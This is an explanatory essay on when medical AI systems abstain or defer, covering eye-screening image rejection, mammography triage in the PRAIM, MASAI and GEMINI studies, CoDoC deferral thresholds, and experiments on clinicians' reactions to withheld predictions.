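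Google's eye-screening model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain standard to protect its accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Slow internet connections also slowed screening, because each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload to a remote server, as Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

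Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid time off. Nurses spent time retaking or even editing rejected photographs, some of which they believed showed healthy eyes. Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the image quality the model requires and what a clinic with few resources can produce. Interviews can show why images failed, but not how much disease went undetected as a result.

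Google's system has since spread. Google counts more than 600,000 screenings and now licenses the model to partners in India and Thailand.

### Who gets an unreadable result

Recent publications give very different rates of ungradable images. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review of deployments, found rates between 3% and 24% in several studies and 36% in another. The trade magazine *Cataract & Refractive Surgery Today* (2026) lists 25.5% for IDx-DR and under 5% for AEYE-DS, both for photographs taken without eye drops to widen the pupil. AEYE-DS is a newer competitor with little real-world use so far.

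Studies can understate how often images are unreadable when they exclude people whose eyes are hard to photograph. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) reports that 11.7% of 1,357 participants in Liberia had no readable image of either eye. This figure leaves out 232 people who had already been excluded because their eye conditions prevented adequate photographs. If none of them had a readable image, including them would raise the share to about a quarter.

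The most detailed breakdown comes from *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026), which followed 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. Staff photographed the patients in 2020 and 2021 without using eye drops, and retakes were not allowed after the software had rejected an image. Only 63.4% of patients received a result. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 26.1% as unreadable, and staff could not obtain a full set of images for the other 10.5%.

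| Patients in Karlsburg | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mean age | 46 with a result, 61 with unreadable images, 64 with no images |
| Pupil under 3 mm | 32% received a result |
| Cataract obscuring the view of the right eye (18 patients) | 61% had unreadable images |
| Severe retinopathy in the left eye (63 patients) | 37% had no images |

These factors overlap, because pupils shrink and cataracts form with age, and Hunfeld and colleagues did not separate their effects. Inpatients at a specialist hospital also have worse eyes than most people at a family doctor's office. About a hundred had already received retinal laser treatment, which would put them outside the US authorization.

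The last row of the table is the most relevant to what a clinic should do after a rejection. The share of patients without images was more than three times as high among those with severe disease as among everyone else, whereas random failures would have made the shares about equal. In the US trial, the prevalence was 30% among unreadable cases and 24% among readable ones, but with only 33 unreadable cases that difference could be chance. Unlike a missing payslip, a retina that the camera cannot capture may itself be a sign that the patient needs treatment, even if only for a cataract.

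### How many go to the follow-up examination

The clearest comparison comes from a programme in which ophthalmologists, not software, read the photographs. In *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*, Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues (2026) followed up 3,121 examinations at Pennsylvania clinics between 2017 and 2019 after which patients were advised to see an eye care provider. Within six months, 28.2% of patients with an unreadable or missing image had attended, compared with 33.0% of those with a readable examination. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054) and remained uncertain after adjustment for age, health and other differences. Both figures may be somewhat low because the researchers could not count visits to outside providers that were missing from the programme's records.

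Studies of AI screening have mostly measured attendance after a referral or an abnormal result, without separating the unreadable cases. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) summarises two trials. In the randomised ACCESS trial of young people with diabetes, 64% of those with an abnormal AI result saw an eye care provider, compared with 22% of the group that received a conventional referral. In Rwanda, 51.5% attended after an immediate AI-supported referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human reading. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) found that only 9 of 64 patients referred at public clinics in India followed the advice, and 5 of those went to facilities that offered no eye care. The harvest was the most common reason for not attending.

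If the Pennsylvania rates applied to the invented clinic, about 14 of its 50 diseased patients with unreadable photographs would see an eye doctor. The 91% sensitivity in the table's second row assumes that all 50 would.

### When rejection is the safer choice

A wrong "no disease" result can leave a patient untreated for a year or more, and rejecting a poor image avoids that mistake. It is safer overall only if enough of the rejected patients are then examined. Let s be the share of diseased patients whom the software would detect from poor photographs, a the share who attend after a "disease" result, and b the share who attend after "insufficient quality". Of every 100 diseased patients with poor photographs, reading them anyway brings 100 × s × a to an eye doctor, and rejecting them brings 100 × b. Rejection therefore gets more diseased patients examined when:

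b > s × a

In Pennsylvania, 37.7% of patients with more than mild retinopathy or deposits at the centre of the retina attended, so a is about 38% and b about 28%. At these rates, rejecting poor photographs finds more disease unless the software can still detect about 75% of the disease in them. But if a rises to the 64% seen in the ACCESS trial while b stays at 28%, the break-even point drops to 44%, and reading the poor photographs could well find more disease. The 44% figure is not a forecast, because prompt results might also raise attendance after a rejection.

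The formula leaves out one harm of wrongly clearing patients and one of rejecting images. A patient whom the software wrongly clears has a reason to avoid eye doctors, while a patient whose image is rejected at least knows they may have the disease. But rejecting images also sends many people without the disease to specialists, which delays treatment for others in a country with as few specialists as Thailand.

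Rejecting a poor image is therefore not always safe. It is a reasonable default where patients can easily get a second examination, but a bad one where most of them will not get one. The software could still report probable disease and withhold only the all-clear, because a haemorrhage visible in a dim photograph is grounds for referral, while the absence of one proves little. This would give some patients a stronger reason to attend than "insufficient quality" does. Developers would have to test this first, since a bright reflection from a young patient's retina can be mistaken for a deposit even in a good photograph.

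### Retakes, eye drops and human readers

Staff can often get a readable image by trying again. In the US trial, 64.7% of participants needed only one attempt, close to the share who received a result in Karlsburg. Another 11.7% needed one or two retakes, and the remaining 23.6% needed drops. The two groups of patients differed, but retakes and drops seem likely to explain most of the gap between Karlsburg's 63.4% and the trial's 96.1%.

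Pupil-dilating drops carry a small risk of acute glaucoma, a sudden rise of pressure in the eye. Hunfeld and colleagues cite a study in which this happened to 2 of 6,760 people. They avoided drops because a screening site may have no ophthalmologist to treat such a case, and Karlsburg has one only once a week. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* (Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues, 2021) describes drops as impractical for screening outside clinics and proposes software that prompts the operator to retake a poor image on the spot. Neither drops nor retakes can do much for a patient with a dense cataract.

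Practice also reduces unreadable images. In Karlsburg, the share of one medical student's images that were unreadable fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. A clinic that screens only a few patients a month may not get enough practice to keep up the skill.

Whether a human reader can help depends on why the software rejected the image. At Karlsburg, images that IDx-DR refused but ophthalmologists could read made up only 5.1% of all available images, so having a doctor read them would have helped few patients. In the deployment where the software found 36% of images ungradable, an ophthalmologist found only 16% ungradable, so a same-day reading could have spared more than half of the rejected patients a trip. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a trial in Thailand's national screening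 programme in which specialists checked every image as a safety measure, although this uses up the scarce expertise that the software is supposed to save.

Patients who still need an appointment may be more likely to attend if staff contact them quickly. In Pennsylvania, 37.6% attended when staff contacted them on the day of the examination or the day after, compared with 22.4% when the records showed no contact. But patients who are easy to reach may be more likely to attend anyway. Among the unreadable cases alone, the pattern was similar but not statistically significant. Booking the eye appointment before the patient leaves the clinic would be a cheap way to test whether the contact itself improves attendance.

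## Breast screening in which the AI leaves some examinations unclassified

An abstention in breast screening may not inconvenience the patient, because radiologists read every examination anyway and the case stays with them. In eye screening, it can send the patient to another clinic on another day.

In the German programme, staff take two X-ray images (mammograms) of each breast. Two radiologists read them independently, which is called double reading. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion persists, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, double reading improves sensitivity but doubles the radiologists' workload, and experienced readers are becoming scarce.

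### How the software sorts examinations

The PRAIM study tested software called Vara MG at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the study's 463,094 women and 119 radiologists. Stefan Bunk is chief technology officer of Vara, which makes the software.

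Vara's models score each examination between 0 (least suspicious) and 1 (most suspicious). One model, tuned to miss few cancers, puts a "normal" tag on the least suspicious examinations, which the radiologist sees in her worklist before she opens the images. She reads the untagged examinations unaided. A second model, tuned to raise few false alarms, picks out highly suspicious examinations. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious in one of these, a "safety net" alert appears and marks the suspicious region. She then changes her assessment or keeps it.

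The software also scored the examinations in the control group, where radiologists reported without it.

| Software's result | All women | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 56.7% | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Unclassified | 41.7% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Coverage was therefore about 58%. That figure is largely a design choice, because the thresholds came from older German data and were chosen to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger alerts for about 1.5%.

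The software never displays "cannot decide". On first reading, an unclassified examination looks the same as a highly suspicious one, since neither has a tag. The radiologist learns that an examination was unclassified only if she judges it normal and no alert appears. A missing tag still indicates a higher risk of cancer. About 140 in 10,000 untagged examinations led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with fewer than 2 in 10,000 of those tagged normal.

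### More cancers found, with no more recalls

After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which in some women would never have become dangerous. Detection of this condition rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but this increase was not statistically significant. The benefit to the women therefore depends on how many of the early findings needed treatment.

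### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM was not a randomized trial, and radiologists could choose whether to use Vara's viewer for each examination. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists reported it in that viewer, and both did so for only 41% of the AI group. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer for all the examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom and consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone used the same program. The control group therefore contained more of the suspicious cases.

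Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit during data collection and changed their analysis. For each examination, they estimated the probability that the radiologists would use the AI viewer, given who they were and whether the software had tagged the examination normal. They then weighted each examination by the probability that it would have been in the other group. If two radiologists use the AI for 900 of 1,000 normal-tagged examinations, each of the 900 counts as 0.1 and each of the other 100 as 0.9, so the weights in each group add up to 90. If they split the 1,000 evenly, the weights in each group add up to 250, so radiologists who split their work evenly have more influence on the result.

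The recall rate was 16% higher with AI than without it before weighting (44.5 versus 38.4 per 1,000 women) but slightly lower after weighting, presumably because radiologists with high recall rates used the AI more often. The cancer detection rate was higher with AI both before weighting (6.4 versus 6.0 per 1,000) and after.

The weights cannot correct for anything a radiologist noticed in the images before choosing a viewer. If radiologists also moved the most worrying untagged examinations to their usual software, the study would understate the gain in detection and make the AI's recall rate look better than it was. A placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect if the adjustment worked, gave a difference of 0.8% (confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%), so a moderate bias remains possible.

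### What produced the gain

PRAIM compares ordinary double reading with a package of normal tags, alerts, a sorted worklist and abstentions. To isolate the effect of abstaining, researchers would need a third group in which the software classified every examination, including the doubtful 40%.

The alerts seem to account for much of the gain in cancer detection. In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert. Radiologists had judged 2,233 of them normal and saw the alert, and they changed their assessment in 1,077 cases. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The diagnoses amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women screened, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them, and the count of 204 is unweighted.

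Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on an untagged one. They may have used the time saved to read the unclassified examinations more carefully, but the study did not measure reading times in the control group.

### Cancers among examinations tagged normal

Radiologists found cancer in 45 women whose examination the software had tagged normal, 1.6% of all the cancers detected. Twenty of these women were in the AI group and 25 in the smaller control group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36. The tag may have led some radiologists to overlook a cancer, as automation bias would predict. But the numbers are small, the choice of viewer affects them too, and radiologists in the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged women (1.2% against 1.1%), which does not suggest careless reading.

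The 45 cases include only cancers that a radiologist noticed. Doctors will have diagnosed others between screening rounds, and these are called interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to count them after two to three years, but no results appear to have been published yet. The follow-up should also show how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were correct.

This gap matters most for a proposal to stop reading the tagged examinations. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read those examinations, cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls were 15% lower and radiologists had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. The calculation subtracts the 20 cancers that radiologists had found in the AI group despite the tag, but it cannot account for cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Removing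 the human reader would also turn the normal tag from a recommendation into a final decision. Vara's *PRAIM*, an undated article by the company, presents the workload figure as an answer to staff shortages and reports that 40% of Germany's screening centres use the software.

Follow-up data exist for a different system, tested in the Swedish MASAI trial. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary double reading or to a workflow in which AI scores determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers in the AI group. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* calls the number of interval cancers comparable, so the 16% difference is better read as evidence against harm than as proof of a reduction. At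 least one radiologist read every examination in the AI group, so the trial does not support leaving tagged examinations unread.

### CoDoC and the choice of threshold

Vara set its thresholds so that chosen shares of examinations would receive tags and alerts. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system that Google DeepMind and Google Research published in 2023, instead learns from past cases when to rely on the AI and when on a clinician. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that each training case must include the AI's confidence score, the clinician's reading and whether disease was present. CoDoC doesn't need the images and leaves the original model unchanged, so in principle a hospital could add it to a commercial product.

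The obvious alternative is to try many thresholds and keep the best. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, the preprint that introduced CoDoC, point out that cancers are so rare that many thresholds may do equally well on a small sample and then perform differently on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths the data first. It estimates how scores are distributed among people with and without the disease, and how often clinicians are right at each score. It then chooses the deferrals that maximise a weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity, where λ is the weight on sensitivity. At any given score, this amounts to:

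defer if λ × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − λ) × (change in specificity) > 0

In an invented example, a band of low scores contains 5% of all women with cancer and 10% of all women without it, and the AI would clear everyone in the band. Radiologists would catch 60% of the cancers in the band but wrongly flag 4% of the healthy women in it. Deferring the band to radiologists therefore raises overall sensitivity by 3 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.4. With equal weights, CoDoC defers. With λ = 0.1, the gain counts as 0.3 and the loss as 0.36, so CoDoC leaves the band to the AI.

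Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres. Combined with double reading, CoDoC matched the sensitivity of double reading alone and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. They also report 25% fewer false positives, although their specificities, 96.9% with CoDoC and 96.1% without it, imply a reduction of about a fifth. However, for two of five commercial products that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays, no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have improved results significantly.

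All of these results came from historical data and relied on the usual assumption that people read deferred cases as they read any other. The English records had one advantage over PRAIM's data because they covered 39 months after each screening and so included cancers that the radiologists had missed.

Dvijotham and Cemgil called the work theoretical and said they were evaluating it further with partners. Other researchers have since built on the idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92% in its test sets. Prospective evidence on breast screening has come from other software, including Vara's, whose trial began two years before CoDoC appeared in its final form.

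### One threshold, unequal groups

A single confidence threshold can affect groups of patients very differently. One way to check is to calculate coverage and the selective error rate separately for each group, as *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) does for classifiers of birds and other everyday images. Suppose a screening programme examines 9,000 women from a group that was common in the training data and 1,000 from a group that was rare.

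| Women | Coverage | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 in the common group | 60% | 1% |
| 1,000 in the rare group, if the model is unsure about them | 30% | 1% |
| 1,000 in the rare group, if the model is overconfident about them | 60% | 5% |

If the model is unsure, overall coverage is 57% and the error rate on answered cases is 1%. If it is overconfident, the figures are 60% and 1.4%. A buyer who saw only these totals would probably not notice that one group gets half as many answers in the first case, or five times as many errors per answer in the second.

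Extra abstention does the rare group little harm in the German programme, but it does more where patients have to make another trip, as in eye screening. Overconfidence is harmful in both settings, and more so if nobody reads the examinations that the software clears.

Abstention can also widen existing gaps in accuracy. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which accuracy fell for the groups that were already worst served, and attributes this to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. Some algorithms balance abstention across groups, but *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that they usually check only broad categories. A programme could balance abstention by age and by breast density separately and still abstain far more often on older women with dense breasts. Rabanser and Papernot also warn that an institution could deliberately misuse abstention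 to defer people it would rather not serve.

PRAIM reports detection and recall rates by age, breast density and screening round. Detection was higher with AI in every subgroup, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The article does not report normal tags and unclassified examinations by subgroup, so a higher rate of unclassified examinations in some subgroups could have gone unnoticed.

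Abstention made one model's results worse on intensive care data. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that identify 25 conditions from chest X-rays and patient records. Across all patients, the main model had a 0.739 chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with a condition above one without it. Withholding the least certain predictions should have raised this figure, but it averaged 0.705 over a range of thresholds.

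The usual calibration figure did not reveal the problem. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged about 2 percentage points over all patients, but 49 points among those who had the condition in question. Patients without a given condition are the majority, so they dominate the average. Across conditions, abstention helped less when the gap among affected patients was larger.

Lechuga López and colleagues describe this as miscalibration by class, but a large gap among affected patients can arise even when the probabilities are correct. If 5% of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient a 5% chance of it, the model is perfectly calibrated. It is also 95% confident that each patient is healthy, and wrong about everyone who is ill. If it abstained only when its confidence fell below 90%, it would never abstain. Breast screening is similar, since software that cleared every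 woman would be right more than 99% of the time.

Rescaling the confidence scores did not help the intensive care model. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average from 0.705 to 0.764, though the improvement varied by condition and was rarely statistically significant. All the data came from one intensive care benchmark. The groups were medical conditions, so the study does not show how abstention would vary by age or ethnicity.

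### Examinations that the AI never read

Thresholds account only for planned abstentions. The GEMINI study, which ran in Aberdeen from February to October 2023, had two further gaps in coverage. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that images from 4,992 women, 29.1% of those eligible, never reached the AI because an old coding error ended the session whenever a mammographer was inactive for 30 minutes. The AI did not read 1,260 (10.4%) of the remaining examinations because they met its exclusion criteria. It was built for examinations with exactly one of each of the four standard views, so one additional image could exclude a woman.

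Together, the two gaps affected more than a third of eligible women. Radiologists found cancer and recalled women at similar rates whether or not the images had reached the AI, so the IT fault seems to have affected women more or less at random. There is less reason to think the exclusions were random, since a woman whose breasts are hard to image is more likely to need an extra view.

Every woman in GEMINI had ordinary double reading. Staff saw the AI's recommendation only when it was to recall a woman whom the radiologists had decided not to recall. Senior readers then reviewed these 1,345 examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers, about 1 per 1,000 women whose images the AI had read. Among all eligible women, the gain was about 0.6 per 1,000.

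De Vries and colleagues do not say whether staff could tell "not read" from "nothing found". In the workflow they describe, neither led to a request for a second look. Since two people had already read the images, a woman could lose only an extra check through this confusion, not her usual care. If the AI had found additional cancers at the same rate in the unread examinations, about six more women would have been diagnosed.

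The distinction is critical in the study's main proposal, a modelled workflow in which the AI replaces the second radiologist whenever it agrees with the first that no recall is needed. This would save up to 31% of the reading work. If the computer system treated a missing result as agreement, an examination the AI had not read would get one human reading and no other check. The second radiologist should therefore skip an examination only when the AI has returned an explicit "no recall" for it. A daily comparison of examinations taken with AI results returned would also have exposed a shortfall as large as 29%.

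## An experiment on clinicians who are told that the AI defers to them

When software returns nothing, staff may take that as good news. The obvious remedy is a message saying that the software is withholding its prediction. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested such a message on 259 clinicians in nine US states, following a plan registered in advance. Simulations usually assume that a deferral leaves people's own judgement unchanged, and the experiment tested that assumption.

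The clinicians made every decision themselves, whatever the software displayed. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes this arrangement from learning to defer, in which the model decides some cases by itself. Although the message in the experiment read "the model defers to you", the clinicians already had the authority to decide, and the software only showed them less.

### Nine patients per clinician

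The patients had acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that rid the body of excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

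Jabbour and colleagues built 45 cases from real patients at a large academic hospital. Each case included the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. At least four physicians had read each patient's full record and rated how likely each disease was, and their average rating served as the correct diagnosis. A treatment counted as correct if it matched the diseases the patient had.

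Every clinician worked through three cases without AI, as a baseline, and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions and 134 to see them with some withheld. Each prediction was a score from 0 to 100 for one disease, with scores above 50 classifying the disease as present. In an invented example, the model scores heart failure at 82, COPD at 15 and pneumonia at 20. The first group sees all three scores, while the second sees "the model defers to you" in place of the pneumonia score.

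The second group had to answer a question about what this message meant before they could continue. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not have predicted that the disease was present, and that clinicians should make their own assessment.

### Choosing what to hide with the answers in hand

The model made 135 predictions, three for each patient, and got 75% of them right. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses, rather than an abstention algorithm, to choose 28 predictions for the software to withhold from the second group. They included about 3 correct predictions among the 28, or 11%, to imitate a mechanism that sometimes hides good advice.

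Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, of which 91% were correct, so they still saw about ten wrong ones. The paper's main text describes all the wrong predictions as withheld, but an appendix says "most, but not all", which agrees with the accuracy figures.

The researchers knew the correct answers when they chose 28 predictions for abstention, and about 25 of those predictions were wrong. A random choice of 28 would have included about 7 wrong ones. A deployed system would have to estimate which predictions are wrong, so the experiment measures how clinicians react to abstention that is more accurate than any real system is likely to achieve.

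### Fewer unneeded treatments, but no fewer missed ones

The main analysis covers only decisions about the 28 selected predictions, which, given the study design, comes to 450 to 490 decisions in each setting. Brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals, and a dagger marks a significant difference from clinicians alone. For treatment, a false negative is a needed drug the clinician did not give, and a false positive is an unneeded drug the clinician gave.

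| Decisions on the 28 predictions | Clinicians alone | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment: accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65)† | 55% (40–69) |
| Treatment: false negatives | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53)† | 42% (31–53)† |
| Treatment: false positives | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79)† | 41% (19–68) |
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 63% (49–76) | 53% (39–67)† | 62% (47–74) |
| Diagnosis: false negatives | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
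| Diagnosis: false positives | 28% (14–47) | 44% (25–65)† | 21% (10–39) |

Seeing the wrong predictions lowered clinicians' treatment accuracy by 12 points and increased both unneeded and missed treatments. When the software withheld those predictions, unneeded treatments returned to the baseline, but missed treatments remained above it. The two randomized groups missed needed treatments in almost the same share of patients, so hiding wrong predictions helped only by sparing other patients a drug they did not need.

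The intervals are wide and overlap even where a difference is significant, probably because much of the uncertainty is about how hard these particular cases are, which affects every setting alike. The 55% accuracy figure also fits poorly with the error rates. If clinicians err on 42% of patients who need a treatment and 41% of those who do not, their accuracy should be 58% or 59%. Jabbour and colleagues presumably estimated each figure with a separate statistical model, and such estimates need not be consistent with each other. The true shortfall against the baseline could therefore be closer to 4 points than 7, and even the 7-point shortfall is not statistically significant.

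The baseline cases always came first, so tired or impatient clinicians might have missed more treatments later regardless of the software. The other 107 predictions give some evidence against this. On those, treatment accuracy rose significantly, from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw everything and 83% in the group with deferrals.

These gains also gave the tool with deferrals the lowest whole-system error, though it used a mechanism that no hospital could buy. When the two sets are weighted by size, treatment accuracy was about 73% for clinicians alone, 75% when they saw every prediction and 77% when the selected predictions were withheld.

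### The registered outcome looks better than the headline

The primary outcome in the registered plan was diagnostic accuracy, but the revised paper reports it in an appendix and puts treatment in the main text. Deferral brought diagnostic accuracy back from 53% to 62%, one point below the baseline, which is close to what its designers hope for. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not significant.

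The 2025 abstract reported relative increases of 18% in missed diagnoses (from 39% to 46%) and 35% in missed treatments (from 31% to 42%). The evidence that deferral leads to undertreatment comes from only one of several measures. That measure was not the primary outcome, and its result was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, so the finding needs to be replicated. It is still a serious warning, because untreated pneumonia harms a patient more directly than a low score on a diagnostic scale does.

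### Why clinicians may have undertreated

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a finding that the disease was absent, even though they had all passed the question about its meaning. Or they may have focused on the scores that were displayed. In the invented case, a clinician who sees a score of 82 for heart failure may attribute the patient's breathlessness to it and stop checking whether the patient also has pneumonia.

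The diagnostic results fit both accounts. When the AI deferred, clinicians missed disease more often than at baseline and reported absent disease less often, as people would if they had simply become more inclined to answer "no". The treatment results fit less well, because unneeded treatments did not fall below the baseline.

Adding a group of clinicians whose tool covers only heart failure and COPD, and never mentions pneumonia, could help to separate the explanations. If they missed as much pneumonia as the clinicians who saw the deferral message, the displayed scores would be the likely cause. If they missed less, the likely cause would be the message.

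Clinicians found the affected cases slightly harder when the AI deferred. On a four-point scale of difficulty, their average rating was 1.27 with deferrals, compared with 1.20 with all predictions shown and 1.17 when working alone. Finding the cases harder evidently did not stop them from missing treatments.

The results by experience and profession are exploratory, and Jabbour and colleagues ran no significance tests on them. Under deferral, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points above baseline among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision support tool before, and 13 points above baseline among the other 181. Experience may teach people what a deferral means, but the experienced group also had a higher baseline rate (35% against 30%), was older, and included larger shares of men and physicians. The paper calls this group "AI-experienced", although the survey question covered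 decision support in general, which need not involve AI.

The effect on accuracy varied by profession, but the increase in missed treatments hardly did. The wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 18 points among the 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and deferral restored 13 of those points. Among the 191 physicians, accuracy fell by 10 points and deferral restored 2. Under deferral, missed treatments were 10 points above baseline for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 11 points above for the physicians, so longer training does not seem to protect against this mistake.

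### How doubtful a prediction must be before hiding it helps

The reaction to a deferral affects where designers should set the threshold. Let q be the chance that a prediction is correct. Let g be the clinicians' accuracy when they see a correct prediction, w their accuracy when they see a wrong one, and d their accuracy when the software withholds it. Withholding improves accuracy when d > q × g + (1 − q) × w, which is the same as:

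q < (d − w) / (g − w)

In the experiment, w was about 50%. Assume that a correct prediction raises accuracy from 62% to 67%, the same five-point gain clinicians made on the 107 mostly correct predictions. If clinicians decided deferred cases as they do alone, d would be 62%, and the software should withhold any prediction with less than a 71% chance of being correct. With the measured d of 55%, it should withhold only predictions with less than a 29% chance.

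Both limits are rough, because the drop from 62% to 55% may be due to chance and g is a guess. But a designer who takes d from unaided work could hide many predictions that clinicians would be better off seeing. In the experiment, withholding was right on either figure, since only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. With a real mechanism, many doubtful predictions would fall between the two limits.

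An online study can only suggest how clinicians would behave on a ward. The survey took about 20 minutes, and participants received a $50 gift card. Mistakes harmed no one, and the clinicians could not examine the patient again or order another test. On a ward, they might feel more pressure to get the answer right, which could increase or decrease their reliance on the software. Nearly all the participants practised hospital medicine, most of them at university hospitals, and all the patients came from a single hospital. Half of the AI cases in the second group contained at least one deferral, and clinicians who saw one only every few weeks might react differently.

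### A deferral on a single yes-or-no question

When the software makes only one prediction and withholds it, no other output stays on the screen to distract the user. This was the case in the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, in which 198 online participants looked for animals in 80 photographs on which the model had deferred. Participants got no message for 20 of the photographs, only a notice that the model had deferred for another 20, only the model's prediction for another 20, and both for the remaining 20.

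With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. The deferral notice alone raised this to 61.9%, a significant gain. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the notice as a sign of a difficult image and concentrated harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, with or without the notice.

Wrong predictions caused the damage. On images that the model had misclassified, participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other three conditions. On images that it had classified correctly, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points compared with seeing no message. The loss was larger than the gain because the same images tended to be hard for both people and the model. Without any message, participants agreed with 69.6% of the model's correct answers but only 44.9% of its wrong ones, so showing a wrong prediction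 could change more participants' answers.

Deferral limited the harm of wrong predictions in both experiments, but only the wildlife participants did better than they would have with no message. Bondi and colleagues reported accuracy without separating missed animals from false sightings, so they could have overlooked a shift like the one among the clinicians. They also doubt that their result would hold for other data, other uses of AI or more expert readers, though the deferral notice helped both wildlife experts who took the same survey.

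The size of the benefit depends on how often the software defers. Their system deferred on about 1% of images, so a gain of 3.5 points on those would add less than 0.04 points to accuracy over all images. In the clinical experiment, the software withheld 28 of 135 predictions, about a fifth, so the clinicians' reaction to the message mattered far more to overall accuracy.

### How abstention affects the next piece of advice

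An abstention may also change how people treat later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this with 455 online participants who made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. The instructions told one group that the software would advise when its input was judged to be beneficial, and this group saw "No advice available." on two decisions picked at random. The other group got advice every time. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people changed their answer to follow it.

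Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, 53.3% of answers changed in the group with abstentions and 38.2% in the group that always received advice. Among everyone else the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts' acceptance of advice fell over the session when the software always gave it, but stayed roughly level when the software sometimes abstained.

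Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because confident people have to work to resolve each recommendation that conflicts with their view. Self-rated experts did report less effort when the software sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this reduction accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

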